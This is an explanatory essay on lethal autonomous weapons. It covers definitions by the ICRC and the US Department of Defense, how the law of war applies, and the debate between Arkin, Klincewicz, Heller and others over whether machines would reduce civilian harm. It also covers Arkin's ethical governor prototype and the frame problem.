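# Autonomous weapons and safety: whether machines make war safer and whether only a ban would do

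## What autonomous weapons are and what the safety dispute is about

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some are decades old. Warships carry guns that find and shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel has had a drone that hunts for radars since the early 1990s. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Anews reported that in November 2026 they gave their experts two more years.

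Some roboticists and ethicists think autonomous weapons would make war less cruel, because machines do not panic, tire or take revenge. Critics reply that the proposed safeguards would not work as well as promised, that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing, and that states should therefore prohibit the weapons. Much of the disagreement depends on which weapons the two sides have in mind and what they mean by "safe".

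### A definition by function

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the US Department of Defense define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, though they have very different interests. The ICRC promotes the law of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, and wants a new treaty, while the Department of Defense buys and uses weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in American weapons, defines them as those that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to apply force to it. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the only change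 from the 2012 directive's wording was the removal of "human" before "operator". This makes little difference, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

An autonomous weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. The weapon compares the reading with a target profile, which is a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Most of the ICRC's legal concerns start from this uncertainty.

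The definition does not depend on a weapon's appearance or on whether it uses artificial intelligence. A land mine that explodes when someone steps on it meets the ICRC's definition, and the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), however, excluded mines from its scope, as did the 2023 version.

Both institutions also exclude weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as navigation or following a target that a person has picked. The ICRC also excludes decision-support software, which helps officers choose targets but does not fire. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American policy institute CSIS, argues instead that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and times the strike. The American definition may change, because a presidential memorandum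 of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

### Four cases

The Predator is a remotely piloted American drone. A crew on the ground watches through its cameras, chooses each target and fires. Software may steady the aircraft or help the crew recognise what the cameras show, but the Predator is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose the targets.

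The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that can circle before it dives. It adds terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon through the last part of its flight to a target a person has already chosen. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators flew the earlier versions most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. If the radio link failed, for example because an enemy jammed it, the guidance could still follow the selected target. The Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps control over which targets are selected.

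A supervised defensive system selects its own targets. The standard example is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that protects a ship against missiles. An operator watches and can cancel or suspend an attack, but the gun needs no approval for each shot. It is therefore an autonomous weapon under both definitions, even though a person supervises it. These systems work this way because attacks may come too fast, or too many at once, for a person to pick targets one by one. The department exempts them from the special senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons, if they defend crewed platforms or staffed installations and aim at equipment, not people. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones do a similar job but are not autonomous weapons in this sense. Outlook India, citing the Ukrainian defence ministry, reported that an operator selects the incoming drone and orders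 the attack, after which the interceptor guides itself.

The fourth and last case is a weapon sent to an area to find its own target. The Israeli Harpy detects a radar by its emissions and destroys it, without anyone having chosen that particular radar beforehand. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it reportedly uses AI to find and attack a wider range of targets on its own, even where jamming prevents radio control. A drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 raised the question of whether the drone had chosen the target itself. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons concerns this kind of weapon.

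The lines between these cases are less clear than the examples suggest. Under the American directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation sighted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one at a time and still count as semi-autonomous.

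Whether a machine operates autonomously can also depend on its orders. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an army used a weapon autonomously. Analysts still disagree about the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used against retreating fighters. A United Nations report of 2021 suggested that it attacked without any data link to an operator, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously.

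### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whether a killing in war is wrongful depends first on the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Three of its rules matter most for autonomous weapons.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. It protects civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Whether a person is protected can depend on facts that no camera records, such as motive. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if he acts to help the enemy, but not if he acts for personal gain. Tanks, warships and other objects that are military by nature are easy to classify. A hotel or a bridge becomes a lawful target only while it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's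 military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. An attacker who is in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians must presume that it is civilian.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Some attacks that kill civilians are therefore lawful. The attacker weighs harm against advantage beforehand, based on what can reasonably be foreseen, so a terrible result does not by itself prove a breach. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and both change with time. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage on the night of an air raid and very little a week later.

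Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. In the ICRC's view, these duties may require a commander to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, if using it is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians.

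All three rules bind people, and an autonomous weapon changes when those people have to make their judgements. A soldier with a rifle assesses a particular person at a particular moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to assess, at activation, every strike that might follow across the whole area for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC therefore treats each attack as beginning at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers differ on this. The user has far more possibilities to consider with a drone that searches a city for hours than with a gun that covers a strip of open sea for ten minutes, and the people and vehicles in the drone's path may change status during the search.

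### Three meanings of "safer"

The claim that autonomous weapons would make war safer can mean three things: fewer deaths among one's own soldiers, fewer civilians wrongly killed (by mistake or in breach of the rules above), or fewer or smaller wars.

An autonomous weapon can protect a commander's own soldiers while endangering civilians. Suppose enemy troops are travelling to the front in ordinary utility trucks. A commander can send a patrol to stop them, or release an autonomous weapon with that type of truck as its target profile. The weapon keeps the patrol out of danger, but the ICRC warns of a high risk that such a weapon will strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A patrol at a roadblock could at least check who was inside.

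The third meaning can also conflict with the other two. A government that expects to lose few soldiers may find it easier to start a war. In a hypothetical case, if machines halved the number of civilians wrongly killed in each war but wars of the same size became three times as frequent, the total number wrongly killed would rise by half. The three meanings do not always conflict, however. A ship's defensive gun protects the crew and, far from civilian traffic, endangers hardly anyone else.

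### Klincewicz's argument against deployment

The best-known proposal for making war safer in the second sense is the ethical governor, a software component that would block any lethal action breaking coded legal rules. Ronald Arkin, the American roboticist who proposed it, argued that a robot with this component, free of fear and anger, should commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, treated this as the strongest case for the weapons and tried to show that the proposal's ambition counts against it.

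Michał Klincewicz, then a researcher at the Humboldt University in Berlin, concedes much to the other side. He assumes that engineers will overcome the present technical limits, and accepts that machines might one day tell civilians from fighters better than people can. He leaves aside long-term fears, such as that wars will become easier to start, and does not ask whether research on the weapons is ethical.

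1. Soldiers suffer from stress, fatigue and strong emotion, and some act outside the chain of command; war crimes, civilian deaths and attacks on their own side can follow. Machines would avoid misconduct of this kind, which seems to make it permissible, and perhaps even obligatory, to put them in soldiers' place.
2. To stay within the law of war, a machine must pick out what matters in a situation without working through everything that does not (the frame problem). Its internal symbols or states must also stand for the right things in the world (the representation problem).
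3. No simple algorithm will do this. Software that solves both problems, even approximately, will be enormously complex.
4. Complex software contains more programming errors, and some of these are vulnerabilities, flaws that an outsider can use to make the system do what its owner did not intend. Outsiders could therefore hack the weapons and even take them over.
5. The harm from hacked weapons would far exceed the harm from soldiers' misconduct, and no protective measure can bring the risk down far enough. Klincewicz states in a note that he takes the comparison of harms for granted and that it needs a fuller defence.
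6. Armed forces should therefore never deploy autonomous weapons, even if somebody develops them.

Klincewicz finds the same conflict in American policy. In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense required weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could cause unintended attacks or let unauthorised parties take control. It also required "safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance", which Klincewicz reads as a demand for weapons that nobody can hack. He argues that developers can meet the first requirement only with software so complex that the second becomes hard, if not impossible, to meet.

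## Whether replacing soldiers with machines reduces harm

Klincewicz grants his opponents that machines would avoid some of the wrongs soldiers commit. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) gives six reasons to expect this of armed robots.

A robot need not protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first because waiting could get him killed, whereas a commander can make a robot wait and accept that it may be destroyed. A robot also has no fear or anger, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. That tendency may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers, such as radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from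 many sources faster. A robot in a team with soldiers could also monitor their behaviour and report abuses, and its presence alone might discourage them.

Arkin does not expect robots to be perfect, but he argues that they only have to do better than soldiers, since any improvement would spare some civilians. He presents this as a forecast. He calls his own laboratory's work, which includes the ethical governor, very preliminary. The problems he lists as unsolved include developing software that can tell combatants from civilians.

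Some of the six reasons also apply to machines that are not autonomous weapons. An unarmed robot with a camera could report abuses. The crew of a remotely piloted drone are in no danger from the people they watch, so they too can wait before they fire. But Arkin notes that people have also misused remotely piloted drones, and that killing from a distance makes it easier to forget that the victims are human. The case for letting the machine choose its targets depends heavily on how badly people judge and behave in war, a subject on which Arkin had figures.

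### What American troops in Iraq reported

The figures come from the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV), which surveyed American troops in Iraq in 2006. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines took part between 28 August and 3 October. The survey was the first in the series to include questions about the treatment of civilians.

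About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated civilians. Mistreatment meant stealing from a civilian, needlessly damaging property, or needlessly hitting or kicking someone (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents thought troops should treat every civilian as an insurgent. 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half said they would report a teammate for unethical behaviour.

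Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as soldiers with low levels. Heavy combat and signs of mental illness were associated with similar increases. The link with anger matters most for Arkin's argument because machines do not feel anger.

These findings are based on what some troops reported about themselves in one war. The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), which covers the following year's survey, describes the weaknesses of a method that had hardly changed. Local medical staff and commanders chose the respondents, depending on their units' other duties, and most came from combat brigades. The report therefore does not estimate how common misconduct was in the army as a whole. The questions about ethics were also new, so there were no established norms to compare the answers with. Troops had an obvious reason to hide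 misconduct, even in an anonymous survey, and had to judge for themselves whether the damage they did was necessary.

Even the 10% is uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) takes its 2006 figures from the same survey, but reports that 13% of soldiers damaged property without need and 6% hit or kicked a civilian. It is hard to see how the overall rate of mistreatment could then be only 10%. The pattern still seems real, since 2,195 soldiers gave much the same answers in 2007.

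Warner and colleagues also tested training as a remedy. Arkin had thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to follow the law of war amid the horror of battle, even after training. In the winter of 2007–08, the officers of one American brigade in Iraq held 60- to 90-minute sessions with their own troops, using clips from war films to start discussions. Before the training, 13.6% of 397 soldiers reported that they had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0% of 421 soldiers about three months afterwards. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Reports of hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

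The study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers could not follow individual soldiers from one survey to the next. Soldiers whose officers had just raised the subject may also have become less willing to admit misconduct. But the result matters for Arkin's argument, because he judges machines by comparing them with human soldiers. If an afternoon's training makes soldiers behave better, a machine has to behave better still to justify replacing them.

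The same researchers also looked for predictors of mistreatment. When they controlled for several factors together, including post-traumatic stress, only the amount of combat a soldier had seen was a statistically significant predictor. They did not test anger separately. Anger may well be one way combat leads to abuse, as Arkin supposes, but a survey that measures both at the same time cannot show whether it is.

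The survey asked troops about insults, kicks and broken property, not about the killings Arkin hopes to prevent. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), cites an estimate that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. Another estimate puts the share at 50% for Afghanistan alone. If either figure is roughly right, much of the killing would continue even if machines without anger replaced soldiers, unless the machines were also better at recognising people. They might still help where fear makes a soldier fire too soon, because a robot can risk waiting to look again.

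### Needless risk to one's own soldiers

Machines could also be worth having because they keep soldiers out of danger, even if they were no safer for civilians. In *Moral Predators* (2010), the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to order people into lethal danger when a safer means would achieve the same legitimate goal equally well. He called this the principle of unnecessary risk. For example, an officer who has a bomb-disposal robot should not send a soldier to defuse the bomb by hand. The principle applies only if other things are equal, so it does not allow an army to protect its soldiers by shifting the danger to civilians.

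Strawser was defending remotely piloted drones, and his principle provides less support for autonomous weapons than it may seem to. A Predator's crew already sits far from the battlefield and would be no safer if the aircraft chose its own targets. Autonomy adds protection only where remote control fails or is too slow, for example under jamming or against a salvo of missiles.

Erich Riesen, in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), extended the argument to other kinds of harm. People who kill by remote control may still suffer psychologically and come to believe they did wrong. An autonomous weapon would spare them these risks as well as the risk of death. Psychological harm to soldiers can be very large. According to Arkin, a third of Israel's casualties in the 1973 war were psychiatric, twice as many as were killed. Riesen adds that autonomous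 weapons could make non-lethal ways of fighting practical, which would also benefit enemy soldiers and civilians.

Riesen's argument covers only weapons that reliably follow the law of war, and many critics doubt that anyone can build them. Some critics also object to sparing soldiers distress, because they think anyone who takes a life ought to be troubled by it. In their view, a soldier's distress is partly a sign that he understood what he was doing. It seems harsh to expect conscripts to bear that distress, since they did not choose to be there.

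### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Heller thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on his conclusions. Real soldiers rely on stereotypes, cling to first impressions and make worse decisions when they are tired or afraid. In the U.S. Army's 2007 survey, soldiers in Iraq reported sleeping an average of 5.6 hours a day. Heller wrote in 2023 that autonomous weapons would eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, because machines are more likely to improve than people are.

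Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that soldiers are flawed but accuse Heller of the opposite mistake, comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. They traced his figure of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects to a company's own material, and another of nearly 95% for detecting weapons to a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed guns in shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of accuracy on a battlefield, where the enemy hides, smoke and weather obscure the view, and the weapon encounters things that were missing from its training data.

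Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can compare soldiers with machines. Armies mostly use AI together with people, so it is often impossible to say whether the person or the machine made a mistake. Israel's Lavender system, for instance, marks people as suspected fighters for officers to approve. One source told the magazine +972 that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that it was a man. Bo also points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that governments have not agreed on what error rate a weapon may have.

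Heller replied to all three in May 2025 in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He agrees that companies' claims deserve suspicion, but argues that the objections about data and testing apply to people too, since no army can train its soldiers for every situation or make them fear for their lives in an exercise. He takes his human benchmark from psychological studies of decision-making and statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot.

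Heller also restates his test, which allows an army to use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state shows that the weapon can comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers would. Weapons may meet this test soon in the air and at sea, but in close fighting in a dense city they may take decades to meet it or never do so. Heller says that if autonomous weapons cannot do better than soldiers, he will join the campaign against them.

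The test is reasonable, but his reply leaves the forecast weaker than it was in 2023. He now calls it a prediction that could turn out wrong, and he offers no battlefield figures to replace the companies'. His rule on the burden of proof also makes Bo's missing statistics a problem for any government that wants to use the weapons. A laboratory study of tired volunteers does not show how often soldiers at a checkpoint shoot the wrong people, and without a figure for that, an army can hardly show that its weapon does at least as well. The gap matters less over open water, where there are few civilians to hit.

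A weapon could also pass Heller's test and still kill more civilians. Suppose that soldiers at checkpoints wrongly shoot at 5 cars in every 1,000 and that a machine wrongly shoots at 3. If the army then uses machines to stop 3,000 cars where its soldiers used to stop 1,000, the machines will wrongly shoot at 9 cars instead of 5. Such an increase in scale is a realistic worry. Schwarz and Renic note that the makers of targeting software prize speed and volume, and cite a report that people working with the American system Maven could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

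Part of the disagreement is moral. Schwarz and Renic think it matters that a machine, however well it performs, does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one. Heller replies that it would be wrong to reject a weapon on those grounds if it killed fewer civilians. More data will not settle this disagreement, though it would help show whether such weapons do kill fewer civilians, and so whether anyone has to make that choice.

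### Machines that always obey

*Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths* (Klincewicz, 2018) lists obedience to orders among the supposed benefits of autonomous weapons. This is plainly an advantage for a commander, but whether it benefits civilians depends on the orders.

Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. Some, such as revenge and recklessness, are failings of the person who pulls the trigger, and a machine would not share them. But the list also includes punishing a population, gaining a strategic advantage and removing people who might take up arms later. Leaders can adopt these as policies, and a machine can carry out their orders without thinking like them.

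Human soldiers sometimes refuse immoral orders. Strawser, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins argued in 2015 that a machine cannot do so if it cannot make moral judgements. This is one of the main arguments against autonomous weapons, though Strawser also supplied one of the main arguments for taking soldiers out of danger.

Heller has two answers. Engineers could program the basic rules of the law of war so that an operator or commander cannot override them, and the weapon would then not attack anyone it had classified as a civilian. In Arkin's design, changing the stored rules would require two people's permission. Heller also thinks that soldiers are far more likely to carry out unlawful orders than to disobey them. He cites a monitoring project that listed 20 places where armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

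The first answer works against a rogue operator but does little against a government that wants a massacre, because the government controls the software and can buy weapons without the block or order both keys turned. It cannot as easily remove its soldiers' ability to refuse. The second answer is harder to assess. The 20 places are evidence that many people obey, but no such list includes the massacres that soldiers prevented by refusing, so nobody knows how often refusal works. Whether a leader has to worry that soldiers will refuse may also matter more than how many do.

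Mercy is a separate question, because the law does not require it. Unless the principle of distinction protects him, an enemy combatant is a lawful target even when he poses no danger at the time. In a Second World War case made well known by the philosopher Michael Walzer, British soldiers at Anzio saw a German enjoying the spring weather in full view and decided to frighten him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, since he would now tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller agrees with the sergeant, arguing that a spared soldier may kill others later and that an army that often showed mercy would lose the war, perhaps to an aggressor.

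It is unclear how much mercy would be lost if machines replaced soldiers. Arkin quotes a study from the Second World War in which only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy, a figure that historians have since disputed. Heller cites about 90% for Vietnam. Arkin treats the reluctance to fire as a weakness of human soldiers, but it must also have saved lives on both sides. Much killing in modern war already happens at a distance, where the attacker never sees a face, so replacing a rocket launcher's crew with software would remove little mercy, though replacing infantry could remove more.

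Surrender differs from mercy because the law protects a soldier who gives up. Heller thinks machines can learn to recognise surrender, since it involves a visible act such as raising one's hands or waving a white flag. Bo notes that many states still think it is difficult to train systems to recognise people who are surrendering or wounded. A person who recognises the gesture must still decide whether to trust it, because the enemy may be luring him into the open. A robot can take that chance without risking a life. But someone has to build it to wait, and a small drone that destroys itself when it attacks cannot take a prisoner.

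### Whether cheaper force means more war

Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that governments will start wars more readily when few of their soldiers die, and that critics even understate it. Voters in democracies also dislike killing foreign civilians. Robert Johns and Graeme Davies (2019) tested this in survey experiments in two Western countries, giving people accounts of military action with different civilian death tolls. Support fell as the toll rose, largely regardless of who the civilians were or how likely the action was to succeed. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, as Arkin hopes, they would remove this restraint as well and make wars easier to start.

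Studies of remotely piloted drones suggest the same. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke report survey experiments in which American respondents supported drone strikes more than operations with ground troops. Such experiments measure how people react to a short description of an imaginary operation. A government's decision to go to war also depends on its allies, its budget and how it expects the enemy to respond.

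Heller does not think the objection justifies a ban. It would apply equally to high-altitude bombers, long-range rockets and every other weapon that keeps soldiers out of reach, most of which no state will give up. It also relies on the danger to soldiers to restrain politicians, and a ban would bind countries under attack as well as aggressors. Heller gives the example of Ukraine, which would have to endanger soldiers whom machines could have replaced. This is a strong reply for wars of self-defence. But it does not reduce the harm of wars that states may start because fewer of their soldiers are at risk, and Heller concludes that the more humane war becomes, the harder it will be to end it.

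Machines may also affect how a crisis unfolds, and some of the evidence on this is more reassuring. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups of players handle the same crisis with either crewed or remotely piloted aircraft. Players were more willing to send a drone, but they also reacted less forcefully when the enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft, since nobody had died. Drones may therefore lead to more incidents but make each one less likely to grow into a war.

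That result may not carry over to autonomous weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame set in East Asia whose players had many autonomous systems. The machines reacted so fast that the crisis escalated without the players intending it. A single game with invented forces cannot show how likely this is. But Lin-Greenberg's players stayed calm partly because they had time to notice that the wreck was only a drone and to decide how much its loss mattered. A weapon that returns fire by itself may do so before anyone can make that decision.

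## Software that applies the law of war, and the frame problem

If machines are to break the law of war less often than soldiers do, some part of their software has to apply that law to each attack. In Arkin's design, the ethical governor does this. He named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. His laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated a prototype in 2009, using a simulated drone. The governor sits between the weapons and the drone's main software, which proposes attacks. It can let a proposed attack through, change the weapon or the release point, or block the attack, but it cannot propose one itself.

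### How the governor decides

The governor starts with a proposed attack and evidence from sensors, maps and outside intelligence. The sensors label each possible target, for example as a "combatant", and give a figure for how certain the label is. The governor turns this evidence into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility. It derives these statements again for every proposed attack.

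It then compares the statements with a list of coded rules. Some come from the law of war and stay the same on every mission, while those from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when its members may fire, change from mission to mission. Each rule either prohibits an attack or requires one. For instance, the prohibition that protects cultural property applies when two statements are true: the software has identified a target, and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

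1. The governor checks that the label on the target reaches a minimum certainty, which planners set before the mission. If it does not, the drone holds its fire and may move to get a better look.
2. The governor checks every prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports the rule to the operator and the planning software.
3. It checks the obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. At least one has to apply, so the drone does not carry out an attack that is merely allowed.
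4. It searches for the least harmful way to attack. Beginning with the weapon most likely to destroy the target, it tries different release points, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from the rest. If even the best of them would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it goes on to a less powerful weapon.
5. If a weapon and release point pass, the drone attacks. If none do, the governor blocks the attack.

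The prototype set its limit on collateral damage from a table with five levels of military importance. It allowed none at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration.

### A convoy near a hospital

In one demonstration, a drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The drone has identified the convoy with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and the orders require attacks on enemy convoys. The governor tries the bomb first, which has an assumed 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a missile. It rejects release points where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then finds one that spares both, though the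 people in the taxi may die, and the drone drops the bomb.

The decision looks reasonable, but the scenario supplied most of it in advance. It identified the hostile vehicles, the hospital and the taxi for the governor. People had also made the judgement that proportionality demands, by scoring the convoy's importance and filling in the table of acceptable harm. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification of targets in the confusion of war was a major assumption of the work.

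Coding details also matter. The team assumed that the bomb could damage buildings within 500 feet and hurt civilians within 2,000 feet. The demonstration applied the hospital rule only to damage to the building, so a nurse crossing the car park would have counted only as another possible casualty.

In another demonstration, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. As written, the rule would also have protected soldiers firing mortars from behind the gravestones, though the law generally allows attacks on them.

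### The frame problem in logic

The governor reasons only about the statements it has. Klincewicz objects that the hard part, working out which facts matter, comes before that reasoning begins. He calls this the frame problem, a term that originally referred to a narrower puzzle in logic.

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described that puzzle in 1969, when researchers hoped that machines could plan by logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a red object inside a house. A program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Suppose the program paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone can see that the object is now blue and in the garden, but the program can prove only that it is in the garden, because neither rule excludes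 the possibility that moving the object changed its colour.

The programmer therefore has to add statements that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. These statements are called frame axioms, and some need conditions of their own. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2005), an unbroken object stays unbroken when something is dropped only if the object is not fragile or is not the thing dropped.

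With M actions and N properties, a programmer needs almost M × N frame axioms, since most actions leave most properties unchanged. A machine with 50 actions and 200 properties has 10,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes three properties, 150 pairs involve a change and the other 9,850 each need a frame axiom.

Logicians wanted to replace all of these with the single rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This rule has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Moving an object into a pot of paint, for example, changes its colour. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because in it a new premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion.

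Early versions gave odd results. In the Yale shooting problem of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. A program that assumed as little unexplained change as possible could not rule out that the gun had unloaded itself during the wait and the man survived. Later methods avoid this. In one, the programmer writes a single statement for each property, covering everything that can change it. For example, an object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or it was blue before and the action did not give it another colour. The machine with 200 properties then needs about 200 statements instead of 9,850 frame axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem in this form is more or less solved.

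### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers took over the name for the wider problem of how a thinking machine finds the few facts that matter among everything it knows. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb explodes.

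The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The last robot, R2D1, can also tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore until the bomb goes off.

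More knowledge would not have saved these robots. R1D1 could have known the probability of every effect, including a 99.7% chance that the bomb would stay on the wagon, and still not have found that fact in time. Dennett concludes that a machine has to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first. A fixed list of important facts would not solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. When someone takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant effect is that the cup can be filled if they are making tea, or that the shelf is clear if they are cleaning.

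### Klincewicz's dilemma

Klincewicz applies the story to the ethical governor. If the governor works through every possible consequence of an attack, it will sit idle like R1D1 and R2D1 while the battle goes on. If it attacks without doing so, it will act as rashly as R1 did and may kill civilians. He writes that soldiers at least know when to stop thinking.

He adds the representation problem: a weapon has to connect its own symbols to things in the world, sometimes in a city where fighters dress as civilians. Dennett's robots didn't face this problem, because the symbol "wagon" already stood for the wagon. Klincewicz points out that the convoy demonstration skips most of the difficulty, since it begins after the drone has "discriminated" the enemy vehicles and "identified" the taxi.

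The prototype would not freeze, however, because it checks a finite list of rules, weapons and release points instead of trying to deduce every consequence of an attack. But it can approve an attack without accounting for something relevant. Suppose one truck in the convoy carries chlorine and the wind is blowing towards the apartment building. Unless a programmer has thought of toxic cargo, the governor will leave the gas out of its estimate and approve the bomb. The programmer can add a rule about chlorine, but the rules will still omit other relevant facts.

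This is a serious weakness in a weapon that has to cope with whatever it meets. Not every weapon has to.

### Narrow tasks, holding fire and human error

Computers have long done well at tasks where the relevant facts are few and known in advance, such as chess. Dennett mentions SHAKEY, an early robot whose surroundings were so bare that it could check everything. A gun that shoots down missiles over open water is in a similar position. It has to measure an object's speed, course and size, and detect whether a friendly aircraft is in the way, but it does not have to recognize a hospital. Klincewicz allows that a weapon without a communications link might be usable in an open desert or at sea, where conditions are fairly predictable.

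Mistakes happen even at sea. In *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, the computer scientist William Fleischman traces the loss of the Iranian airliner in 1988, with 290 people on board, partly to its radar label being mixed up with that of a friendly fighter coming in to land. This was a very simple case of the representation problem, since a symbol stood for the wrong aircraft.

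A task stays narrow only as long as people choose a suitable place and time and switch the weapon off when conditions change. If they do, the designers need neither a general solution to the frame problem nor the enormously complex software on which Klincewicz's argument about hacking depends. His argument therefore does not support a ban on every autonomous weapon, though it remains a good argument against a drone that searches a city for people to kill.

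Another possible answer is to make holding fire the default. The governor already works this way, since it allows an attack only if nothing prohibits it and there is an order to attack. If the governor has not finished its checks, the weapon does not fire. For a drone hunting a convoy, the delay usually means a missed opportunity, but if a ship's gun fires a few seconds late, the crew may die.

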